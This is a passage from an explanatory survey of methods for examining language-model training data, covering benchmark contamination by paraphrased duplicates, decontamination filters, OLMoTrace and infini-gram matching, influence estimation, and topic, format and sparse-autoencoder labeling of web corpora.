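Spiesberger and colleagues tested this in post-training. They split 250 MuSR mysteries in half and had a program write four new versions of each mystery in the first half, keeping the solution but changing the story. They mixed the 500 new versions with 9,500 ordinary training examples and trained three models on the mixture. They trained other copies of the models on ordinary examples only.

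After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the second half, for which they had seen no duplicates. For Olmo 3, there was no gap after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The results for the two Qwen models are more convincing because the versions trained with duplicates were already ahead after five passes.

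These gains show the effect duplicates could have, but they don't measure how much contamination has raised any published MuSR score, because the group found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The group used four duplicates per mystery in 10,000 examples to match its estimate for MBPP. MBPP's simple tasks have many more equivalents than most test questions, so the natural rate is probably lower for harder benchmarks.

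### Why decontamination filters miss duplicates

Developers usually try to remove test questions before training, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the reports on nine models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method described in these reports compares strings, usually runs of 10 to 20 tokens. The report on Gemini 2.5 also mentions a semantic method but doesn't describe it.

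The group then ran several of these filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The most effective was GPT-4's, which looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent and 0.6 percent. But the pairs came from data that the Olmo team had already decontaminated, so the easiest copies to catch may already have been removed. The figures therefore don't measure the share of all contamination that such filters remove.

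Developers still rely on string matching. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a group of open models, describes a filter that looks for runs of eight tokens from a test question and then extends each match. The filter found little contamination, but the report acknowledges that it can't find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) notes that translation is a particular problem for multilingual corpora, because a translated question can raise a model's score without sharing any text with the original.

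Contamination rates can also be low because of what researchers count or how much of a corpus they search. *FLUX* (2026) reports test questions in only 243 of about 62 million documents and describes the filtered data as contamination-free. But those documents matched 322 questions from MMLU, which is more than 2 percent of its main test set if the search covered all of the roughly 14,000 questions in that set. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that nine of twelve benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3 percent of their questions in each of four corpora. However, it searched samples of at most a million documents per corpus, and a full corpus such as DCLM-baseline has about three billion.

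### Why the two 2026 studies differ so much

Yoneda and colleagues found that a looser search added 36 questions to the 338 that exact matching had flagged. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for most or all of the problems in two benchmarks. Both results can be right because the two groups looked for different things.

The definition of a duplicate explains a large part of the gap. SoftMatcha 2 matches only similar words in the same order, so it can't find pairs of different problems solved by the same algorithm. These pairs make up 63 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 43 percent of the MBPP duplicates.

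The two studies also share no benchmarks. Yoneda and colleagues mostly used questions about school and university subjects, and their only programming benchmark was HumanEval, for which soft matching found nothing new. Programming tasks are more likely to have equivalents because many need the same few algorithms. Spiesberger and colleagues' results ranged from no duplicates for MuSR to duplicates for every MBPP task.

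Checking more matches also finds more duplicates. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 percent of the CodeForces problems, but the group found a duplicate for about 76 percent when it checked 100 matches per dataset. Yoneda and colleagues searched far more text, but only for close variants of each phrase. The datasets also differ, since FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, while Olmo's post-training data includes many exercises written to teach a model to solve problems.

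MBPP allows a more direct comparison with exact search. Xu and colleagues found that at most 1.4 percent of its questions were dirty in any of their four corpora, while Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for every question. The corpora differ, but most of this gap must come from how each group defined a match.

### Quotations, templates and equivalent problems

Researchers disagree about how much of this should count as contamination. One question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, quotes a 1777 record of the Continental Congress and then asks about the government of that time. The matching passage in FineWeb-Edu contains the quotation but not the question. Yoneda and colleagues counted this as contamination. Their definition seems too broad, because a model that has read the source still has to answer the question. The same objection applies to SQuAD's Wikipedia passages.

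Questions that share only a template are harder to classify. Yoneda and colleagues counted "What is 163/4?" as a leak of "What is 123 / 8?", but they called it a false positive when the corpus asked for *x* in *x* + 7 = 19 and the test asked for *x* in 3*x* + 5 = 29. A model can't copy the answer in either case, but it can learn the method, especially if a worked solution follows the question in the corpus, as it does for one of the MATH questions they found.

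*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for defining contamination broadly, to include paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data if they point toward the right answer. By that standard, hardly any test of common knowledge could be clean. Even Spiesberger and colleagues' narrower definition covers a lot of ordinary teaching material. One MBPP task is to remove the odd numbers from a list, and most introductions to programming contain something similar.

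Equivalent problems in the training data make a score misleading if it is meant to show that a model can solve unfamiliar problems, but practicing on simple functions is a reasonable way to learn to write them, if that is all the score is meant to show. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that developers may deliberately train on every common task, and that the resulting models can still be useful.

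They propose testing each model on a second benchmark of the same kind. If training on duplicates raises only the first score, the model has probably learned something specific to that test. Their evidence is mixed. Training on MuSR duplicates didn't improve performance on another set of detective puzzles, but those puzzles were so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, close to the 24 or so expected from guessing. For ZebraLogic, the second test consisted of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. For MBPP, they trained Olmo 3 on alternative solutions to half of the tasks, and its score on HumanEval rose from 55 to 67 percent. Training on exact copies of the same tasks did not raise it. So for MBPP, the benchmark with the most natural duplicates, training on equivalent problems seems to have taught the model something about programming in general.

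## What does a match or a count say about the model?

Training on test questions doesn't always raise a model's score, and training on reworded versions of them sometimes does. The effect of any other text found in a corpus is similarly uncertain. If a sentence in a model's answer also occurs in the training data, the model may have copied it, or it may have put common words in their usual order. If the model knows a fact that occurs there ten thousand times, it may have learned the fact through repetition, or the fact may just be easy to learn.

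### How OLMoTrace traces an answer

Infini-gram looks up a phrase the user chooses, while OLMoTrace takes a model's whole answer and highlights the parts that occur word for word in that model's training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents the tool as the first to do this within seconds for trillions of tokens. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including post-training data.

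OLMoTrace first finds the longest matching pieces of the answer, called spans. A span must consist of whole words and can't continue past a full stop or a line break. Looking up every possible piece would take far too many searches, so OLMoTrace uses the suffix array to search only once from each token. In the "banana$" example, the search for "nab" failed between two neighboring rows, "na$" and "nana$". Both rows begin with "na", so "na" is the longest match. In the same way, OLMoTrace searches for all the text from a token to the end of the answer, which nearly always fails, and compares that text with the two neighboring rows to find the longest match. It then drops any span that lies inside a longer one.

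Most of these spans are too ordinary to be interesting. The program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Six very common words in a row, each making up 1 percent of the corpus, score 10⁻¹². Three rare words, each making up one in 100,000, score 10⁻¹⁵, so the program ranks them ahead. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans, but that led to less relevant documents.

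For each span it keeps, the program fetches up to ten passages, picking them at random if there are more than ten. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight, so a long highlight may not occur in full in any single document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query, and rates each one's relevance as high, medium or low.

In a test with 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the passages took 4.46 seconds on average. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the program keeps 23 spans for an answer of that length. Text without a highlight may therefore still match the training data, because the program may have dropped its span.

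When OLMoTrace launched in April 2025, it covered OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct, according to *Going beyond open data* from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 added Olmo 3 that November, but it doesn't appear to have published a full list of the models covered in late 2026.

### Are the documents relevant?

Liu and colleagues had an expert rate the top five documents for each of the 98 conversations from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (a direct match with what the user probably wanted). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with the expert's, so the team then used it as a judge while adjusting the program's settings. With the final settings, GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to 63 percent of the first documents and 55 percent of the top five. It rated the other 45 percent of the top five as being about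 something else or only about the broader subject.

In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the programmer Willison (2025) describes asking Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly stated that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents OLMoTrace found were related to him. One match, "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", came from a page about another man.

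The scoring method helps explain this result because it treats words as if they occurred independently, so it doesn't account for stock phrases. If each of the eight words in that match made up one in 1,000 words of the corpus, the phrase would score 10⁻²⁴, far below the score for the three rare words in the earlier example. Long stock phrases are therefore scored as unusual even if thousands of pages contain them.

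### How much text repeats anyway?

A match is informative only if it would be unlikely by chance. One way to judge this is to measure how often new human-written text matches a corpus. Liu and colleagues did this in the infini-gram paper, using a language model built only from counts.

An ordinary 5-gram model predicts the next token from the four before it. It counts how often each token follows those four in the corpus. The infini-gram model instead uses the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus. If *s* is that stretch, the probability that the next token is *w* is

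P(*w*) = count(*s* followed by *w*) / count(*s*).

Suppose a text begins "In winter the last ferry leaves at". The corpus doesn't contain all seven words in sequence, but it contains the last six four times, and "six" follows three of those times. The model therefore gives "six" a probability of 75 percent. The effective n is the number of matched words plus one, which is 7 here. A 5-gram model would look only at "last ferry leaves at", which may occur hundreds of times and usually continue with "ten".

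Liu and colleagues built the infini-gram model from 360 billion tokens of The Pile, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test text. They took 50 documents from each part of The Pile's validation set and counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. The infini-gram model was correct for 47 percent of tokens and the 5-gram model for 29 percent. When the effective n was 16 or more, the infini-gram model was correct for more than 75 percent of tokens.

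The median effective n was 7, so for at least half of the tokens, the six tokens before them also appeared in the same order somewhere in the corpus, even though people had written these texts and the obvious copies had been removed. A match of six tokens, or about four or five words, is therefore weak evidence that a model copied anything. OLMoTrace's corpus is almost 13 times as large, so chance matches in it should be somewhat longer. But after a match of 16 tokens or more, the text usually continues just as it does in the corpus, probably because much of it is quotation or boilerplate.

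The 47 percent doesn't measure how much human writing is copied. The model was good at finishing words such as "hippopotamus", phrases such as "born in" and names such as "Trinity College", but poor at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. The test documents also came from the same sources as the corpus, so other writing might match it less.

When Llama 2 70B generated text by always picking the most probable next token, the text had longer matches in The Pile than human text did. When it sampled from the likely tokens instead, the matches were about as long as those for human text. Liu and colleagues interpreted the longer matches as a sign of memorization, but they could also arise because always picking the most probable token favors conventional wording. Meta hasn't released Llama 2's training data, so nobody outside the company knows how much of The Pile it includes.

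The counting model also predicted some tokens to which Llama 2 assigned very low probability, and combining the two gave better predictions than Llama 2 alone. *The COUNT* (2026) continues this line of work and releases n-gram counts from the whole Dolma 3 pretraining corpus.

### Do models do better on frequent terms?

A count can be informative even if no single document is. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested whether models calculate better with numbers that are common in their training data. They used three models that EleutherAI had trained on The Pile, the largest of them GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appears in the corpus, then asked the models to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second up to 50, or to convert units of time.

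They ranked the first numbers by frequency and subtracted the accuracy for the bottom tenth from the accuracy for the top tenth. For the time conversions, they ranked by how often the number and the unit occurred within five words of each other. These are the results for GPT-J with eight solved examples in the prompt:

| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap between frequent and rare terms |
|---|---|---|
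| Multiplication | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Years to months | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 99.6% | 0 points |

Razeghi and colleagues argued that a model that had really learned to multiply would do equally well with 23 and 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points. Even the rarer numbers occurred millions of times in its pretraining corpus.

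The paper made no causal claim and acknowledged possible confounders. An obvious one is problem difficulty. The top tenth of the roughly 100 first numbers contains only ten, and the most common numbers in English text are mostly small or round. Multiplying by 2 or 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, however often each number occurs. The conversion from decades to years fits this explanation, since the model only has to add a zero, and the gap disappeared once GPT-J had a few examples. A fairer test would compare numbers of equal difficulty or change their frequencies in the training data. The result is also dated, because leading models now answer nearly all such problems correctly, which leaves no room for a gap.

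### Frequency and the inside of a model

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for the effect of counts in a model's internal activity. While a model processes "Miles Davis plays the", it represents "Miles Davis" as a list of numbers, *s*. Its final layer produces another list, *o*, from which it chooses "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula comes close to it:

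*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

Here *W* is a table of numbers and *b* is a list of numbers, and both are the same for every musician. Merullo and colleagues call such a relation linear. They estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples for each of 24 relations, such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. They tested the formula by using it to edit *s* so that the model would name a different instrument, and recorded how often the model did so.

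They also counted how often the two terms of each pair, such as a musician and an instrument, occurred in the same training sequence. WIMBD's index gives such counts for a whole corpus but not for the part a model had seen by a given point in training, so they wrote a program that searches the training batches in order. It took about a day on 900 processors to search 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms.

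Edits worked better for relations whose pairs had occurred together more often. The correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the first term alone and 0.59 for the second. In OLMo 7B, edits succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on average for relations whose pairs had occurred together at least 1,000 times. The threshold for the same success rate was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B.

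This is better evidence than a comparison of finished models, because Merullo and colleagues examined eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Relations with frequent pairs were already linear at the first point, so long training alone can't explain the pattern. But frequent relations may also be simpler, for example because they have fewer possible answers, and the researchers did not vary the counts to test this.

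A low count also doesn't mean that the model lacks the knowledge. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of the stars, even though stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average and the edits worked just 44 percent of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then tried the reverse, estimating counts from the model. If this worked, researchers could learn something about the training data of models whose developers release only the weights. They fitted a statistical model on OLMo's measurements and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count for 65 percent of terms, compared with 31 percent for guessing the average count. When they fitted on GPT-J and applied the result to OLMo, the advantage over guessing the average was much smaller, at 49 percent against 41.

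Individual estimates can be very inaccurate. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in The Pile, but the method estimated 5,826 occurrences from the question of who Prince William's mother was, and 131 from the same question about Prince Harry. The method could give a rough picture of which subjects a closed corpus covers, but it can't show whether a particular name is common or rare in that corpus.

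### Newer studies with open corpora

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) includes the kind of experiment that Razeghi and colleagues recommended. It examines how models learn to compare things, such as the areas of two countries. In controlled training runs, models went through three phases, and in one of them they relied on how frequent the names were. The paper attributes this phase to the uneven distribution of names in ordinary text, where a few are very common and most are rare. It then looks for the same phases in four OLMo 2 models, using 26 checkpoints of each. The smaller models did not reliably learn the country task, so the wider test of nine kinds of comparison uses only the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

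If reliance on frequency is a phase, a correlation between counts and answers depends partly on when researchers measure it. A strong correlation in a small or briefly trained model may be weak evidence of one in a larger model trained on the same text.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examines which tense models use with a given year. It builds two simple models from counts in OLMo 2's training data, one based on n-grams and one on which words occur in the same sentence. OLMo 2's predictions were closer to those of the counting models than to random baselines. This is an easy test to pass, because any model that has learned English will use the past tense with 1950, and so will a model built from counts. The agreement shows that the counts help predict the model's behavior, but both could simply reflect how people write.

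A more basic problem is that some studies don't count in quite the right data. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) used infini-gram to compare the frequencies of sequences that models had and hadn't memorized. Some sequences that are 64 tokens long with OLMo 2's tokenizer are only 46 with the index's Llama 2 tokenizer, so the paper calls its frequencies approximate. It gives no frequencies for Olmo 3, because infini-gram's public service had no index of that model's data.

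*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for training text that could explain how confident models say they are. It lists Dolma 1.7 as OLMo 2's pretraining data and uses WIMBD's public index of that corpus, but OLMo 2 was pretrained on OLMo-mix-1124. A document from Dolma 1.7 may therefore not be in OLMo 2's training data, and if it isn't, it can't have influenced the model, however well it fits the answer.

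### From a match to a cause

A training text caused an answer if the model would have answered differently without it. Checking this directly requires removing the text and retraining the model, which takes far too much compute to do for each document in a pretraining corpus.

An example from OLMoTrace shows how little a match can establish. OLMo 2's answer to a question about the Space Needle included the phrase "was built for the 1962 World's Fair", and the tool displayed ten documents containing the same words. Removing any one of them from the training data would probably not have changed the answer, because the other nine would remain. Removing all ten might not have changed it either, since many other pages surely give the same fact in different words. The model could have learned the fact from those pages, but an exact search can't find them.

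A match can also arise because the model and a document's author followed the same rules. OLMo 2 solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics contest, and the line of its solution that calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10 appears word for word in its post-training data. Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorized this line. That is possible, but a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line, because there is only one standard way to write it.

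Influence-based methods try to estimate the effect of a text from gradients, without retraining the model. A text's gradient shows how each of the model's parameters would change if the model trained on that text. If a document and an answer have similar gradients, training on the document should make the answer more likely.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed a method of this kind called TrackStar. Its score for a training text *z* and an answer *q* is

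influence(*z*, *q*) = *G*(*z*) · *G*(*q*),

where *G* is a corrected gradient and the dot means that the program multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Among the corrections, the method compresses billions of numbers to 65,536 and scales every gradient to the same length. Otherwise, a few unusual documents with very large gradients would come out on top for every question.

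### Retrieval compared with measured influence

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two passes through C4, which has 160 billion tokens by their tokenizer. They compared TrackStar with an older gradient method, an embedding search and BM25 on 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is. For each fact, each method chose ten sentences from 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

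They checked whether any of the ten sentences stated the fact. They also measured each sentence's effect by training the finished model for one more step on that sentence alone and recording how much more probable the correct answer became.

BM25, which uses no information about the model, was best at finding sentences that stated the fact, but the sentences TrackStar found had a larger effect on the model. So the text that best supports an answer is often not the text that most affects how likely the model is to give it.

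Chang and colleagues also found that many of the influential texts TrackStar retrieved from C4 stated the fact, but others only reinforced general expectations, such as what kind of answer a question calls for or which names are common. For example, a page about other American colleges could make "USA" a more likely answer for Carleton College's location, even if the page doesn't mention Carleton.

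The two kinds of text became more alike as the models grew and trained on more tokens. The gap may therefore be smaller for current models, most of which are much larger and train on far more text. Chang and colleagues didn't test exact matching, so their result applies to OLMoTrace only indirectly.

Their measure of influence is also limited, because it shows only how one more exposure to a text changes a finished model. If the model learned a fact from a sentence early in training, another exposure to that sentence might have almost no effect. The test can therefore miss texts that were important during training. Even so, it measures the model itself, which a search of the corpus cannot do.

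Gradient methods also take a lot of computation and storage, because they have to run the model on every training document and store the result. Storing 65,536 numbers per document, at two bytes each, would take about 48 TB for the 365 million documents in C4, compared with 1.3 TiB for infini-gram's index. The 3.16 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would need more than 400 TB. Liu and colleagues consider influence methods unworkable for trillions of tokens and use word-for-word overlap as a stand-in, assuming that matching documents are likely to have been influential. The results from Chang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that assumption, at least for facts.

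### A match as something to inspect

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as having caused the model's answer, or even as evidence that the answer is true. They present OLMoTrace as a way to explore where a model may have learned to produce certain words. Willison's irrelevant matches are a nuisance for that purpose, but they don't refute anything the paper claims. Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 promised more than OLMoTrace can deliver when it said users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

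OLMoTrace has still helped Ai2 find a likely source of one model error. OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. Ai2 reports that OLMoTrace found the false date in several post-training examples. Ai2 removed text about such dates before post-training the 32B model. These examples plausibly explain the error because the date was specific and wrong, so the model was unlikely to have produced it from general knowledge or common phrasing. Ai2 doesn't report whether the 32B model also gave the false date, which would have tested this explanation.

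That kind of test is much easier in post-training, which accounts for only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted behavior to individual examples and try out targeted fixes. For pretraining, researchers have to rely on estimates. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) reports that writing with a lot of dialogue had an outsized influence on Olmo's ability to reason about social situations. Searching for phrases from the model's answers probably wouldn't have suggested this, because the influence came from a type of writing rather than particular words.

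## Can a corpus be described without knowing what to search for?

All the searches described so far start from something the researcher already has, such as a phrase, a test question or a model's answer. A program has to start from the documents to find what nobody thought to look for. Researchers have tried categorizing every document, grouping similar documents, and recording which concepts a language model detects in each text.

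### Twenty-four topics and twenty-four formats

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, which assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, or kinds of page. A ferry company's timetable and a passenger's blog post about a delayed ferry could both have the topic Transportation, but the timetable's format would be Structured Data and the post's would be Personal Blog.

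The group wanted a small number of categories that people would recognize, each covering a reasonable share of the corpus. They drafted a list after studying existing ones, including the volunteer-run directory Curlie and Google's advertising categories. They had Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, sort sample pages, and revised the definitions after reading its choices. They folded small subjects into larger ones, so mathematics is part of Science & Technology and recipes count as tutorials. They also merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. The list therefore depends partly on what a language model can recognize from a page's text and address.

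Running the large model on a whole corpus would have cost far too much. The group trained two classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it, first on a million pages that a cheaper model had labeled and then on 80,000 that the large model had labeled. The classifiers then labeled a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, with these results:

| Topic | Share | Format | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
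| Entertainment | 8.1% | Personal Blog | 22.9% |
| Politics | 7.9% | Product Page | 11.5% |
| Finance & Business | 7.5% | News Article | 9.0% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | Comment Section | 8.3% |
| Health | 6.5% | Content Listing | 7.9% |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9% | Nonfiction Writing | 6.6% |
| Education & Jobs | 5.5% | Knowledge Article | 3.6% |
| Literature | 4.9% | Tutorial | 3.6% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | News from organizations | 3.4% |
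| Religion | 4.8% | Listicle | 3.1% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | Academic Writing | 2.7% |
| Food & Dining | 3.6% | Audio Transcript | 2.5% |
| Travel | 3.3% | Spam / Ads | 2.2% |
| Crime & Law | 3.1% | Structured Data | 2.1% |
| Games | 3.0% | Creative Writing | 1.9% |
| Transportation | 2.7% | User Review | 1.9% |
| Software | 2.7% | About an organization | 1.7% |
| Art & Design | 2.4% | About a person | 1.1% |
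| Fashion & Beauty | 2.4% | Truncated | 0.9% |
| History | 2.3% | Q&A Forum | 0.8% |
| Software Development | 2.2% | Customer Support | 0.8% |
| Hardware | 2.1% | Legal Notices | 0.6% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | Documentation | 0.6% |
| Adult | 1.1% | FAQ | 0.4% |

These shares describe the web text left after filters and deduplication had cut it from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion, not the web itself. Adult pages probably make up a larger share of the raw crawl, because filters of this kind usually block adult sites.

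The classifiers chose the same topic as the large model for 93.5 percent of test pages and the same format for 91.8 percent. These figures exclude pages where the large model was less than 75 percent confident (14 percent of pages for topics and 21 percent for formats). They also measure agreement with the large model rather than with human judgments.

Labels can be used to describe how a filter changes a corpus. When Wettig and colleagues kept the pages that the FineWeb-Edu quality classifier scored highest, the share of Science & Technology rose from 4.1 to 15.8 percent and that of knowledge articles from 3.6 to 15.2 percent, while Entertainment fell from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. The filter behind DCLM-baseline changed the mix differently, raising the share of comment sections from 8.3 to 12.4 percent and that of creative writing from 1.9 to 5.4 percent.

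The group also tested how much of each filter's benefit these shifts explain. They trained models with a billion parameters on randomly chosen pages, with the same proportions of topics and formats as each filter's selection. This reproduced 84 percent of the FineWeb-Edu filter's average gain on nine tests, but only 35 percent of the DCLM filter's. Most of the DCLM filter's benefit therefore seems to come from differences between pages with the same topic and format, which these labels can't capture.

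### Twelve labels for every document

*Essential-Web v1.0* applies the same approach to 23.6 billion documents. Three of its twelve categories are levels of a library-style subject code, such as Science, then Mathematics, then Algebra. Two more describe the type of page, one of which uses WebOrganizer's formats. The rest cover the kind of knowledge and thinking on the page, its depth of reasoning, its technical correctness, the education it assumes, and whether text extraction left artifacts or lost content. A page can have a second label in each category.

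Essential AI had a 32-billion-parameter model label 105 million pages, then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on some of those labels. The smaller size alone made labeling 3.6 times faster. Shortening the model's answers from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times faster, and leaving out the instructions, which the trained model no longer needed, made it 1.4 times faster again. One GPU could then label 70 pages a second instead of 1.4, and the whole corpus took about 90,000 GPU-hours. At the larger model's speed, it would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours, or more than a year on the same 512 GPUs.

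Anyone can now select pages by label without processing the text again. In a test on 103 million pages, selecting those labeled Mathematics returned 0.5 percent of all pages but 97.6 percent of the pages from 42 trusted mathematics sites. This recall is high, but people had chosen the sites because at least 90 percent of their content was mathematical. A proof in the middle of a personal blog is probably harder to recognize.

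### How Essential AI measured agreement

To check the labels, Essential AI compared them with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages. Two annotators agreed on a page if they had at least one label in common. The percentage of agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two annotators each mark 90 percent of pages as complete and 10 percent as cut off, entirely at random. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of pages. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

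κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ),

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two annotators agreed on 91 percent of pages, κ would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The table gives the small model's average κ with the two stronger models in eight of the twelve categories.

| Category | κ |
|---|---|
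| Subject, broadest level | 0.88 |
| Page type (WebOrganizer's formats) | 0.88 |
| Depth of reasoning | 0.87 |
| Education level | 0.79 |
| Technical correctness | 0.72 |
| Subject, finest level | 0.63 |
| Missing content | 0.48 |
| Extraction debris | 0.27 |

Selecting pages by broad subject or page type is therefore much safer than selecting them by the labels for extraction debris. On those labels, the small model agreed with the other models for 79 percent of pages, compared with the 71 percent expected by chance.

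Some of the high values are also less reassuring than they look. On depth of reasoning, the small model scored 0.87, while the larger model it learned from scored 0.67. But expected chance agreement was also higher for the small model, at 89 percent compared with 69 percent. The small model may use fewer different labels, or it may give two labels more often, which makes a match on at least one label more likely.

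The stronger models are not necessarily right either. Essential AI asked six people to label 1,150 documents in four categories, with three people working on each half. The average κ between two people was between 0.38 and 0.54. All six agreed more with the two models they were compared with than with the other people, and the models had a κ of 0.81 with each other. Essential AI uses this result to justify using models as the reference. It does show that models apply the definitions more consistently, but models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes. The low agreement between people suggests that some of the definitions are vague. The four categories also did not include technical correctness, for which a reliable reference matters most.

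### What a fixed list can't express

The designers of a list of labels decide in advance which differences between documents count. WebOrganizer, for example, has no label for dialogue. A page full of dialogue could be labeled Creative Writing, Audio Transcript or Comment Section, and each of those labels also covers pages without dialogue. Wettig and colleagues point out that the labels don't record spelling mistakes or factual errors either.

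Rare material is a particular problem because every WebOrganizer category had to cover a reasonable share of the corpus, which left no categories for rare kinds of text. A kind of text that makes up one page in 10,000 would account for 2.4 million documents in Essential-Web, but it would be grouped into a larger category. Essential-Web's finer subject categories help with rare subjects, but not with other rare properties, such as an unusual tone. Adding a category requires running a model over the whole corpus again.

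Wettig and colleagues acknowledge that a short list of categories can hide important phenomena and that the web could reasonably be divided in many other ways. They suggest dividing the categories further and allowing several labels per page. Either change would make the description more detailed, but someone would still have to think of each label.

### Clustering

Clustering uses embeddings, as embedding search does, to group documents without a list of categories. In k-means, a common method, the user chooses a number of clusters, *k*, and the program places *k* center points among the embeddings. It assigns every document to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its documents, and repeats these two steps until the centers barely move. The clusters have no names, so a person or a language model has to read examples from each one and describe what they have in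 common.

Wettig and colleagues divided their corpus into 24 clusters and compared them with their labels. They used normalized mutual information,

NMI = 2*I*(*X*; *Y*) / (*H*(*X*) + *H*(*Y*)),

where *I* is the amount of information that one set of labels gives about the other and *H* measures how varied each set is. The result is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. For clusters and topics it was 0.46, and for clusters and formats only 0.13. Topics and formats themselves had an NMI of about 0.10, so a page's topic says little about its format.

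Embeddings reflect what a text means more than what kind of writing it is, so clustering can turn up an unexpected subject but is a poor way to find an unexpected style. If a corpus contained a ferry timetable, a complaint about a late ferry and a train timetable, clusters like these would probably put the two ferry texts together, although a person interested in kinds of writing would pair the timetables. The problem isn't a shortage of clusters, since using 576 made hardly any difference to the NMI values.

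### Turning a document into a list of features

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a method that can detect both. A language model, which they call the reader, processes a document, and a second network translates the reader's internal activity into concepts people can understand. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text or one that will train on it.

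For every token, the reader computes a long list of numbers, *x*, called its activation. Each number usually plays a part in representing many concepts, so people can't interpret the numbers one by one. A sparse autoencoder turns *x* into a longer list, *a*, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from *a*:

*a* = σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁), *x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂.

The tables *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the lists *b*₁ and *b*₂ come from training, and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. One common training goal, which Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe, is to minimize

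‖*x̂* − *x*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁.

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the total size of the entries in *a*, so the autoencoder is penalized for each feature it uses, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It learns to describe each token with a few features out of a large number, and many of these features each correspond to a single concept.

To name a feature, Jiang and colleagues show a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and ask what sets the first ten apart. For a whole document, they take each feature's highest value on any token. With three invented features, "The ferry leaves at nine" might look like this:

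| Token | Boats | Times of day | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ferry | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |
| leaves | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| at | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| nine | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Highest value | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0 |

The document has the features "boats" and "times of day" but not "sarcasm." Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B as the reader, with a 65,536-feature autoencoder from Goodfire. One pass through the reader therefore tests a text for tens of thousands of properties.

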